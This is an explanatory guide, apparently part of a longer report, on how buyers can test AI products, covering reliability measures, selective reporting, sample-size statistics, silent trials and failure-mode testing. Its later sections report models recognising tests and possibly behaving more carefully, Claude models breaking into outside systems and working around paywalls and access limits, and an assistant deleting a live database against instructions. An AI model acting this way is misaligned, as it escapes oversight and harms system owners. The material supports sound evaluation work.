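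NIST's *New Report*, which summarises AI 800-3, gives a real example of this difference. A group of models scored about 83% on both word problems about tables and judgements of whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question, but their results varied more between questions.

Princeton researchers ran 14 models on each task five times and reworded the instructions. The same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next, and a harmless change of wording could make it fail. For models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks. Buyers can still ask what share of tasks a product completed on every run, as well as its average success rate.

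### Which settings and tools did the testers use?

Settings can change a model's results, so the International Network advises evaluators to record the reasoning setting, the instructions, the company hosting the model, and whether the model's safety filters were on. Buyers should also ask which tools, such as web search, the model could use. The International Network warns that answers can vary between runs even with the model's randomness setting at zero, partly because of how the host groups requests.

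It is easy to miss how many attempts a model was given at each problem. Some tests allow several and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. A product that succeeds on 40% of independent attempts would have a pass@5 score of 92%. That score may be fair for writing software if an automatic check can pick out the working version, but it would badly mislead a customer who receives one answer and cannot tell whether it is right.

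Testers can also fit a product to its test by rewriting the instructions until the score improves. Adjusting a product is legitimate, but the final score should come from questions not used for the adjustment. The International Network calls failure to separate the two sets of questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping the rest for the final test. Buyers should ask whether the product they receive will include the adjusted instructions.

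### Which results did the vendor leave out?

Suppose a vendor has ten versions of a product, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on a different random set of 200 questions. By luck alone, the best result will average about 75%. If the vendor publishes only that result, customers will see an improvement that does not exist.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores and ranks the models. During the period studied, it let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

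In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. On a standard Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, a lead of that size means that users would prefer the model's answer about 64% of the time. The exact gain depends on how much the versions differ, but when the researchers entered several versions on the real site, even a few entries brought large gains, and small differences between the underlying models were enough.

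Vendors can also be selective in their choice of benchmarks, settings, customer sites or groups of users. A buyer can ask how many versions and tests the vendor tried and request all the results. It can also ask whether the vendor wrote down its plan before testing, a practice called preregistration, because a dated plan makes missing results visible. NIST's blind testing programme addresses the problem by posting results for every system a developer submits.

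### Did the model recognise the test?

Some models write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. An invented company name or an unusually tidy problem could reveal the test. If a model then behaves more carefully than it would with a real customer, the test overstates how safe the model is.

The International Network published the most recent guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026. It warns that a model's behaviour may shift in response to such cues, and asks evaluators to report any signs of awareness alongside the results and discuss how they might affect the findings. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Measuring this unspoken awareness is still an open research problem.

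Suppose a customer service agent refuses to reveal another customer's details in all 100 test conversations, and in 40 of them its reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. The other 60 are better evidence of how it will behave in use, although the agent may have recognised some of those as tests without mentioning it. An evaluator could rewrite the conversations to look like the company's real ones and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it does, the original result was partly a product of the test. If it doesn't, the agent may still have recognised the new versions as tests.

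The problem of models recognising tests is probably most serious for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent follows rules or protects private information. Recognising a test does not by itself help a model solve a hard problem, although it could in principle do worse on purpose. Vendors should therefore say how they looked for signs that the model recognised the test, especially when they advertise a product as safe. Automated searches of the transcripts can help, but someone needs to check a sample by hand.

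### What should the report contain?

NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers many of these questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or assess AI systems. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March.

Under NIST's draft best practices, evaluators should state what they are trying to measure, how they will use the results, and whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or only approximates it (Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). They should give confidence intervals or standard errors with the scores and avoid claims that go beyond what the test covered. According to the Princeton comment, the draft would also have evaluators document their settings and consider publishing results for individual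 questions as well as averages. The draft treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

NIST does not appear to have finalised its draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2. In early December 2026, NIST's list of updates from the centre responsible included no final version, though the list may be incomplete. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Buyers can already write the draft's requests into a contract, but a vendor that claims "compliance with NIST AI 800-2" is referring to a draft.

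*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) proposes combining details of the benchmark, the test run and the model in a single online record. Each record shows whether anyone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. A plain-language view for non-specialists describes missing settings in sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The cards identify gaps but do not grade the developer.

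Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Most lacked both the randomness setting and the limit on answer length. For the typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the information listed in their scheme was available. No benchmark's record linked to a preregistered plan.

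Developers documented their own tests worse than outsiders did. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs that both groups had reported, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none. The figures cover only public records that the researchers' software could collect. Developers may have published some of the missing details elsewhere or kept them private, so a buyer can ask for them.

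Independent confirmation was also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of them. The threshold doesn't account for random variation, so some of these differences may be due to chance, especially on short benchmarks.

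## How can a buyer test a system before relying on it?

Independent results exist for few products, so a buyer who wants results besides the vendor's usually has to run its own test. The best test material is the buyer's own past cases, because the vendor did not choose them and they resemble future cases. A careful test starts with a sample of these, then runs the system in the background on live cases, and only then lets a small number of people use it.

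Suppose a city's caseworkers answer all 40,000 written questions it receives each year about food assistance, rent relief and other benefits. A vendor offers a chatbot that would reply to residents directly. The city and its results are invented, but researchers and public bodies have recently tested somewhat similar tools in Los Angeles, Colorado and Alaska. Their experience shows where such a test can go wrong.

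### Write down the decision first

Before anyone sees a reply from the chatbot, the city writes down what it will use the test to decide, which is whether the chatbot may answer routine questions without a caseworker reading the reply first.

The city also has to say what counts as an error. A reply with the wrong opening hours is a nuisance, but an eligible family wrongly told not to apply could lose months of food assistance. The city therefore requires that fewer than 10% of replies contain any error, and that fewer than 1% contain a serious one that could make a resident lose money or miss a deadline. It also limits how many questions the chatbot may pass back to staff, because the chatbot could otherwise meet both requirements by answering hardly anything.

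If the city waits until the results are in to decide what is acceptable, a team that has spent months on the project may find reasons to accept whatever number it gets. The Open Contracting Partnership similarly advises governments to set and weight their criteria before they read any proposals.

The limits should take account of how well caseworkers do now. If 12% of their replies contain an error, a 2% limit would rule out a chatbot with half their error rate. Stricter limits for software may still be justified, because a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks, while one caseworker's misunderstanding affects only that caseworker's clients.

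### Draw a sample of past cases

The number of cases depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a rough expected error rate p and a margin of error E, the usual formula at 95% confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

For an expected rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, a buyer needs 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.0009, or about 384 cases. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would require four times as many cases. The size of the archive hardly matters, so a city with four million past questions would also need about 384.

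If the chatbot got 10% of the 384 questions wrong, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, so the city could not conclude that it met the limit. To be confident that the true rate is below 10%, the city would need to find no more than about 26 errors, or 7%.

This calculation assumes a random sample. Staff who pick "typical" inquiries tend to leave out those that ramble, contain two questions or took three emails to sort out. The city should also judge the replies by today's rules, since the correct answer to last year's question may have changed.

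A random sample will contain few examples of anything rare. If 5% of the questions are in Spanish, the city will get about 19 of them, which is too few to judge how well the chatbot handles Spanish. Spanish needs closer testing because the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) found that some states' food assistance chatbots perform inconsistently in Spanish and struggle with nuanced questions about eligibility. The city therefore draws another 100 Spanish questions and reports the results separately. If the chatbot gets 25 of these wrong, the city has found a serious weakness. Adding them to the main sample would give 51 errors in 484 cases, or 10.5%, so the chatbot would appear to fail a limit that it meets on the city's usual mix of questions.

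Records of past mistakes are a good source of difficult test cases. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) built 770 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the US food assistance programme. They took the topics partly from federal data on errors in real cases, such as unreported income and wrongly applied deductions. For 25 of the questions, the right answer depended on details about the client. For example, an older person could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger adult without a disability could not. A city buying a chatbot could write pairs of questions that differ only in such a detail and check whether the answers change correctly. It would have to search more deliberately for failures that nobody has recorded yet.

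### Settle the right answers before seeing the chatbot's

Two caseworkers separately list the facts a correct reply to each question must contain. A third settles any disagreements. None of them sees the chatbot's reply until the list is final, because a fluent wrong answer can persuade people who would otherwise have got the question right.

Gosciak and colleagues measured this effect in an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. On easy questions, caseworkers who saw no suggestion were right 75% of the time. Those who saw a wrong suggestion, presented as a chatbot's, were right about 30% of the time.

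Markers then compare the chatbot's replies with the list. If they are also marking caseworkers' replies, the city should mix the two sets and remove greetings and formatting that would reveal who or what wrote each reply.

The test should use the form of question that residents will use, which won't include a list of answers to choose from. Gosciak and colleagues tested a chatbot that Nava, a public benefit corporation, had developed for caseworkers in Los Angeles. They asked it 89 questions in two forms. It got 85% right when it could choose from a list of answers and 76% when it had to write its own. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 89 questions.

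### Compare with current practice and a simpler tool

The city still has the replies that caseworkers sent to the same 384 residents. Suppose 46 of those replies contained an error, compared with 26 of the chatbot's. Both were wrong on eight questions, so only the caseworkers were wrong on 38 and only the chatbot on 18. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Those last 18 cases are worth reading one by one, because those residents would have been worse off with the chatbot.

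Old records can make a new tool look better than it is. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool they had built with Colorado's unemployment insurance agency. It drafts the follow-up questions that staff send to claimants and their former employers. The researchers sampled 200 past claims and excluded any that the eight participating staff had originally handled. Each participant used the tool in some weeks and not in others. Agency reviewers then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

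| Comparison | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|
| Tool alone, against what the agency originally sent | 54% preferred the tool's draft, 31% the original |
| Staff without the tool, against what the agency originally sent | 56% preferred the new draft, 26% the original |
| Staff with the tool, against staff without it | No clear difference |

The first row rests on only 90 comparisons, and chance could explain the result. An agency that saw only that row might still have bought the tool, especially since all eight staff called it useful. In the second row, staff working without help also did better than the old records. The tool did not save them time either, since the average difference was four seconds.

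Magesh and colleagues offer several explanations. The participants may have been better than average, they had no backlog, and they may have taken more care because they were in a trial. The tool might still help inexperienced staff on a busy day, but the trial could not show this because nobody in it worked under those conditions. The city can learn from Colorado by asking some caseworkers to answer a share of the 384 questions from scratch. If they do as well as the chatbot when they have enough time, hiring another caseworker is one option.

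The city should also test a simpler tool, such as a search box that finds the right page of the official rules, because it may not need the chatbot if the simpler tool does nearly as well. Nava PBC moved in this direction in one experiment, after checking its chatbot's answers against programme rules and finding that their accuracy varied widely. The team tried having the model summarise the policy it had found instead of answering the question.

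### What a test without errors proves

Even if the chatbot made no serious errors in the 384 cases, the true rate could still be above zero, because rare errors may not have turned up. If 1% of replies contained a serious error, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 cases without a serious error show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after n cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

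For the city's test, the upper limit is 3/384, or about 0.8%, which just meets the city's maximum for serious errors. At that rate, 40,000 questions a year would still leave about 310 residents with seriously wrong answers. One serious error in the sample would have raised the upper limit to about 1.2%, and the chatbot would have failed.

| Serious errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
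|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474 | 4,740 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 630,000 |

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for summarising hospital patients' condition and treatment, made a claim that belongs in the last column. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. The company advertised an error rate or "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000", according to a September 2024 announcement by the Office of the Texas Attorney General. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* also quotes a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, the same proportion.

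To support that figure, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, so there were enough to check, but checking a summary takes much more work than producing one.

The number might be easier to reach if Pieces counted statements instead of summaries. If each summary contained 20 statements, 15,000 summaries would contain 300,000. These would be weaker evidence than 300,000 independent statements, because errors in the same summary often have a common cause. A doctor reading the advertisement could also easily take "1 per 100,000" to mean patients. The Attorney General's announcement doesn't specify the unit or what made a hallucination "severe".

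A hospital could not have confirmed the advertised rate of one severe error per 100,000 summaries with a test of ordinary size. Finding no severe errors in 300 summaries would have ruled out only rates above 1%, a thousand times the advertised rate. But finding even one would have cast serious doubt on the claim, because the chance of that is only 0.3% if the advertised rate is correct.

The Attorney General's investigation found that Pieces's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing, as Fox reported in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The two sides settled, so no court decided who was right. Under the five-year agreement, if Pieces advertises such a metric, it must either explain what the metric means and how it calculated the figure or hire an independent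 auditor. Buyers can ask any vendor for the same explanation and for the number of cases checked.

### Run a silent trial

In a silent trial, a system processes live cases, but the people handling those cases don't see its output. For a month, the city passes each new question to the chatbot while caseworkers reply as usual. The city then grades a fresh random sample of the chatbot's replies. To find mistakes by either the chatbot or the caseworkers quickly, it can also read the cases where their answers differ.

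Live cases can differ from old ones in ways that nobody thought to check. *The silent trial* describes a program meant to recognise a blocked kidney in infants. Its AUROC was 0.90 on earlier data but 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial, where no doctor acted on the bad predictions. The team found that the infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format all differed from the earlier data. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent trial data.

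The city might find that residents now attach photographs of letters, which the chatbot can't read, or that the chatbot still quotes last year's income limits. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials in medicine before randomised trials, which are expensive.

A silent trial of a chatbot lets the city test the first answer in each conversation but not how the chatbot handles the rest. Residents see only the caseworker's reply, so any follow-up question they send responds to that reply and not to the chatbot's.

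### Try it with a small group of users

A live pilot can test whole conversations. The city might send a random 10% of residents to the chatbot for ten weeks, which would produce about 770 conversations, and let them switch to a caseworker at any time. Random selection matters because residents who volunteer to use a chatbot probably have simpler questions. Staff would check a sample of conversations every week. Before the pilot starts, the city would decide what should stop it, such as a resident losing a payment because of a wrong reply.

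The pilot should also measure what happens after the reply. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how often a system answers accurately, which a benchmark can measure, from whether it improves people's work, which requires watching them use it. A resident may receive a correct reply, misunderstand it and call the city anyway. Counting how many people ask again within a week would help show how often this happens.

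If the city decides to have caseworkers approve each reply before it goes out, it has to test the caseworkers and the chatbot together, because people do not reliably catch a chatbot's errors or accept its correct answers. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers scored 49% on their own and about 76% with suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate, well below what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), so a buyer could not have used a satisfaction survey to judge how accurate the chatbot was. Before the pilot, the city could add some deliberately wrong replies to a practice session on old cases and count how many the caseworkers catch.

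People may also stop using a tool that tests well. During a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot in Los Angeles, usage tended to decline over time, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. Nava PBC lists some of the reasons, most of which a test on past cases would have missed. Some staff checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed. Others wanted local information it lacked, such as nearby shelters, or worried that its rules were out of date and asked for a "last updated" date on every answer.

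### NIST's draft framework

In August 2026, NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for organisations that want to design their own evaluations. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In a "TEVV-Athlon", the organisation puts a system through a set of "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. The draft includes a worked example and practical guidance, and NIST took comments until 6 October.

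Marks (2026) names the method's four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. In the first, "articulate and organize", the city would write down its decision and its limits. In "define and construct", it would choose the cases, the answer key and the comparisons. It would then run the test, including the silent trial and the pilot, in "apply and measure". In "synthesize and interrogate", it would work out what it can conclude from the results.

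The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a compliance consultant, considers this a strength, because organisations can become good at completing an assessment without learning much from it. He also cites the draft's warning that a system tuned to a particular measure may not do well in the real world, and its advice to combine several methods. But without a standard list, an organisation can design an easy test, so a vendor's statement that its product "completed a TEVV-Athlon" would mean little until a buyer had read what the test contained.

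### The cost for small buyers

This testing takes time that a small town may not have. If two caseworkers each spend ten minutes per question working out the right answer, and marking takes five minutes for each chatbot reply and each staff reply, the 384 cases need about 190 hours. The silent trial and pilot add more. Colorado's agency had to take staff away from a backlog of real claims for its trial, which Magesh and colleagues write came "at a real cost".

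A smaller test can still expose a bad product. With 100 cases, the work falls to about 50 hours and the margin of error at a 10% error rate grows to about 6 points. If the chatbot gets 30 of the 100 wrong, its true error rate is very probably above 20%, and the town can stop testing. If the result is close to the limit, the town can test more cases. It should decide in advance to stop early only for a clear failure, since stopping at the first good result would favour the product.

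Very small tests provide much less assurance. Alaska's court system prepared 91 questions to test a chatbot that helps people deal with the estates of relatives who have died, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. After several rounds, the team cut the list to 15 for continued checks. Asking 15 questions is a sensible way to check whether an update has broken something. But even if the chatbot answered all 15 correctly, its error rate on similar questions could be as high as 18%, compared with about 3% after 91 correct answers.

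Buyers can share the work of testing. If ten cities in one state each check 300 replies from the same chatbot and find no serious errors, they have 3,000 clean cases and can put the rate of serious errors below about 0.1%. No single city could check that many replies alone. The cities would need to use the same version and settings, and each would still have to test questions about its own programmes. They should also publish their results separately, because the chatbot may do badly in one city even if the average is good, much as results for the same sepsis model varied between hospitals.

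Outside bodies may eventually take on some of this testing. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University that is developing a shared environment in which large panels of people try commercial AI products on realistic tasks. Such panels could show a city how people use a chatbot and where they give up on it. They would be less useful for checking the chatbot's answers about the city's own rent relief rules.

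### Vendors who help with the test

Vendors often take part in pilots, and a product may do well because the vendor's engineers are on hand to fix it. In Alaska, the court team recorded and judged each answer, and the vendor, LawDroid, then refined the chatbot's responses. This is a good way to improve a product, but those questions are no longer a fair test of it.

The vendor may also help write up the results. Chen and Esposito, who work for Nava, the vendor in the Los Angeles project, reported on it with university researchers in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. According to Digital Government Hub's summary, the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. But caseworkers in the experiment saw suggestions that the researchers had written in advance, with accuracy set anywhere from 53% to 100%. The result shows how much suggestions of a given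 quality could help, not what caseworkers achieved with Nava's chatbot in their daily work.

If the city refuses the vendor's help, the chatbot may fail only because it is badly configured. The city can let the vendor set up and adjust the chatbot on one group of cases, then freeze the version and test it on cases the vendor has never seen. City employees should choose and mark those cases. During the pilot, the vendor should provide only the support it will provide under the contract, and log every change. If the pilot is free, the Open Contracting Partnership suggests asking what the vendor usually charges.

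### Vendors who keep the test cases

When the chatbot runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every test question. Even if the contract forbids training on them, the city would have trouble proving a breach.

Colorado avoided this by keeping everything inside the agency's own secure computing environment, so claimants' records never left it. This limited the researchers to models they could download and run there. Many commercial chatbots are available only on the vendor's servers, so few cities could do the same.

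Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's blind testing programme also keeps its data secret, but only in select areas. These do not yet include benefits.

A simpler defence is for the city to test the chatbot on new questions from its own mail. About 770 arrive every week, and the vendor cannot have trained on them before they were asked. The city can keep its answer key private, remove names and other personal details before sending anything, and draw new cases for every round. It can also repeat some old questions alongside the new ones. If the chatbot gets 97% of the old questions right but only 85% of equally difficult new ones, the vendor has probably tuned it to the old set, and the city should rely on the 85% figure.

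## How can an outsider find the ways a system fails?

A buyer who tests a system on past cases can learn how often it is wrong without learning where. The invented city in the last section found errors in about 7% of its chatbot's replies to residents. The city might accept those errors if they affected all residents equally, but probably not if most of them affected people who write in Spanish. The average can be the same in both situations, as these invented results for 1,000 cases show.

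| | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

One group made up a tenth of the cases but accounted for 30 of the 50 errors, so people in it were more than 13 times as likely as everyone else to get a wrong answer. If accuracy in that group fell to 50%, overall accuracy would still be 93%.

A failure mode is a recognisable way a system goes wrong, together with the conditions that cause it. An outsider can find many failure modes without seeing inside the model, by choosing inputs and comparing the outputs.

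### Break the results down

The easiest method is to break down results the tester already has. The city could calculate error rates by language, by benefit programme and by conditions such as the length of the question. This can reveal gaps like the one in Epic's second sepsis model, which was much worse at ranking patients admitted from the emergency department than at ranking all patients.

Small groups need extra cases, as Spanish questions did in the city's test. A group that makes up a tenth of a 384-case sample has about 38 cases, and if the system gets 70% of those right, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way.

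Checking many groups can produce false alarms. If a system treats 20 groups equally well and the tester tests each at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will stand out by luck. A surprising result for one group is therefore a reason to test new cases from that group before drawing a conclusion.

Testers can also read all the errors together and look for what they have in common. The city might notice that half of the wrong replies went to people who had moved house that year, a group nobody had thought to list.

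A model's results can also depend on which company hosts it, since some hosts serve a degraded version. For its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis ran six openly available models on its own servers and compared them with the same models on 103 commercial hosting services. Of those services, 24 scored significantly below the firm's own copies, far more than chance would explain.

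To detect these differences, the firm ran each question in its test of long documents 25 times instead of 10. The extra runs and improved marking narrowed the average margin of error from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. Repetition is useful here because both copies of the model answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set affects both.

### Change details that should not matter

A tester can reword a question, reorder the options or change an applicant's name, then check whether the answer stays the same. The tester doesn't have to work out the right answer first, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. This avoids most of the work involved in a test like the city's.

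AA-Symmetry, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis (2026), applies this method to 120 questions. The firm reorders the options, swaps their labels and negates yes-or-no questions, then measures how consistent the model's probabilities are. Negating a question should flip the answer, so a model that answers "yes" to both "Is this household eligible?" and "Is this household ineligible?" has contradicted itself.

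An AI system can give different answers to the same question, so testers who measure how often rewording changes an answer also need to measure how often the answer changes when they repeat the question exactly. If 8% of answers change after rewording and 6% change after an exact repeat, rewording accounts for little of the change.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the completed version of the Princeton research mentioned earlier. It tested how rewording affects AI agents, which carry out tasks such as issuing refunds. Each agent received five rewordings of every task. Some models were much more sensitive to the rewording than others, and the latest ones generally did slightly better.

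Their measure divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, which could miss some failures. If rewording breaks ten answers and repairs ten others, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed. A buyer should therefore count the changed answers. Consistency alone doesn't prove quality, since a chatbot that wrongly told every household it was ineligible would show no changed answers.

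### Send the same request several times

Rabanser and colleagues also repeated each original task five times. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer service tasks. They set the models' randomness to zero where they could, but results still varied between runs.

To measure this, the researchers take the share of successful runs on each task, *p*, and average the following score over all the tasks:

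consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds on all five attempts or fails on all five. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

As in the preliminary results, reliability improved much less than accuracy. The overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changes such as rewording, and how well agents predict their own success. It rose moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways and don't always use the same one. The study used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and companies have released newer models since.

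A buyer who repeats a task to look for failures needs more runs than they might expect. If an agent fails at a task one time in five, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all succeed. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Few buyers can run every case that many times, so they should save this testing for tasks where a failure would do serious damage.

An agent that could recognize its likely failures could ask for help. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after each task, and found that the ratings matched actual success rates more closely in recent models than in older ones. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one has ratings that match perfectly, and its supervisor can't tell which fifth of the work to check. Agents generally got better at distinguishing their successes from their failures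 on customer service tasks. On general tasks they showed no clear improvement, and some of the newest models did worse.

### Ask for something the system cannot know

A city could ask its chatbot about a programme that doesn't exist, describe a household without giving its income, or request advice on a divorce. The chatbot should ask for the missing detail, decline, or pass the question to a caseworker. A university could give its essay detector a shopping list and see whether it returns a confident score.

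The tester should mix cases the system should decline with ordinary ones, because a chatbot that declined everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The tester should report separately how often the system declined when it should have and how often it declined when it could have answered.

Agents may also lose information when one of their tools fails. Rabanser and colleagues simulated such faults, including failed logins and broken connections, with a probability of 20%. Most models performed nearly as well as they did without the faults. They may not cope as well with incomplete requests, because a failed tool usually returns an error message, whereas an agent gets no signal when a resident forgets to mention a detail.

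### Separate wrong answers from admissions of ignorance

A language model that doesn't know a fact can admit it or guess. Ordinary accuracy scoring counts both as failures, although a wrong answer usually does more harm than "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that distinguishes the two. The current version has 3,000 questions, which Artificial Analysis puts to each model once. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public in October 2026, so earlier scores are not comparable with the ones below.

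In October and November 2026, leading models guessed wrongly on between 4% and 59% of the questions they did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate". The formula in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%. That rate applies only to the other 42%, so Carbon was wrong on about 4.6% of all questions (11% of 42%).

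The firm also publishes a net score, which equals the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The figures marked "about" in the table can be calculated from this score.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% | about 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | about 37% |
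| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 9% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to get wrong. The highest of the rates, 59%, is for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra's accuracy second only to Fable 5.2's. Astra's accuracy is therefore between about 65% and 79%, which means it gave wrong answers to between about 12% and 21% of all the questions.

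The term "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", apparently using the result for a lower effort setting. But the rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. Voss also reported that the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers made up at most 2.3% of the total. Neither percentage predicts how often the model will be wrong for a customer, whose questions may be much easier than the benchmark's.

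The best model for a buyer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Out of 1,000 questions, Fable 5.2 would get about 310 more right than Gemini 4 Argon and about 100 more wrong. If leaving a question unanswered does no harm, Fable 5.2 is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. A city might well think that wrong advice about food assistance is that harmful. The benchmark measures what a model can recall, so a product that looks up its answers may behave quite differently. The buyer should count right, wrong and declined answers separately in its own test.

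### Try to make it fail on purpose

In adversarial testing, people try to make a system break its rules, as a hostile or mischievous user might. For example, they might try to get another customer's details or a refund that company policy forbids. A successful attempt proves that the failure is possible, but not that ordinary users will often encounter it. An attempt may fail because the testers lacked skill or because the model detected the test.

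Testers should get the vendor's permission, use invented records and isolate the system from anything real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which that isolation failed. Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Testers therefore need to check that the system is actually isolated, whatever the model has been told.

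### Read incident reports

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways its developers had not intended. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. The company sorts the cases into four categories:

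- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less serious than the four break-ins. A Korean summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that most of these cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given. The tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web and filling in forms. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures, but users give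 agents ambiguous tasks every day.

A buyer could turn this account into a test by asking an agent for a document behind a paywall, in an environment where nothing real is at stake, and checking whether the agent stops and explains the problem. A test that checks only whether the agent obtained the document would count the workaround as a success.

An outsider can also base tests on other incidents. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and a New York City chatbot that advised businesses to break the law. The city in the example could ask its own chatbot similar questions.

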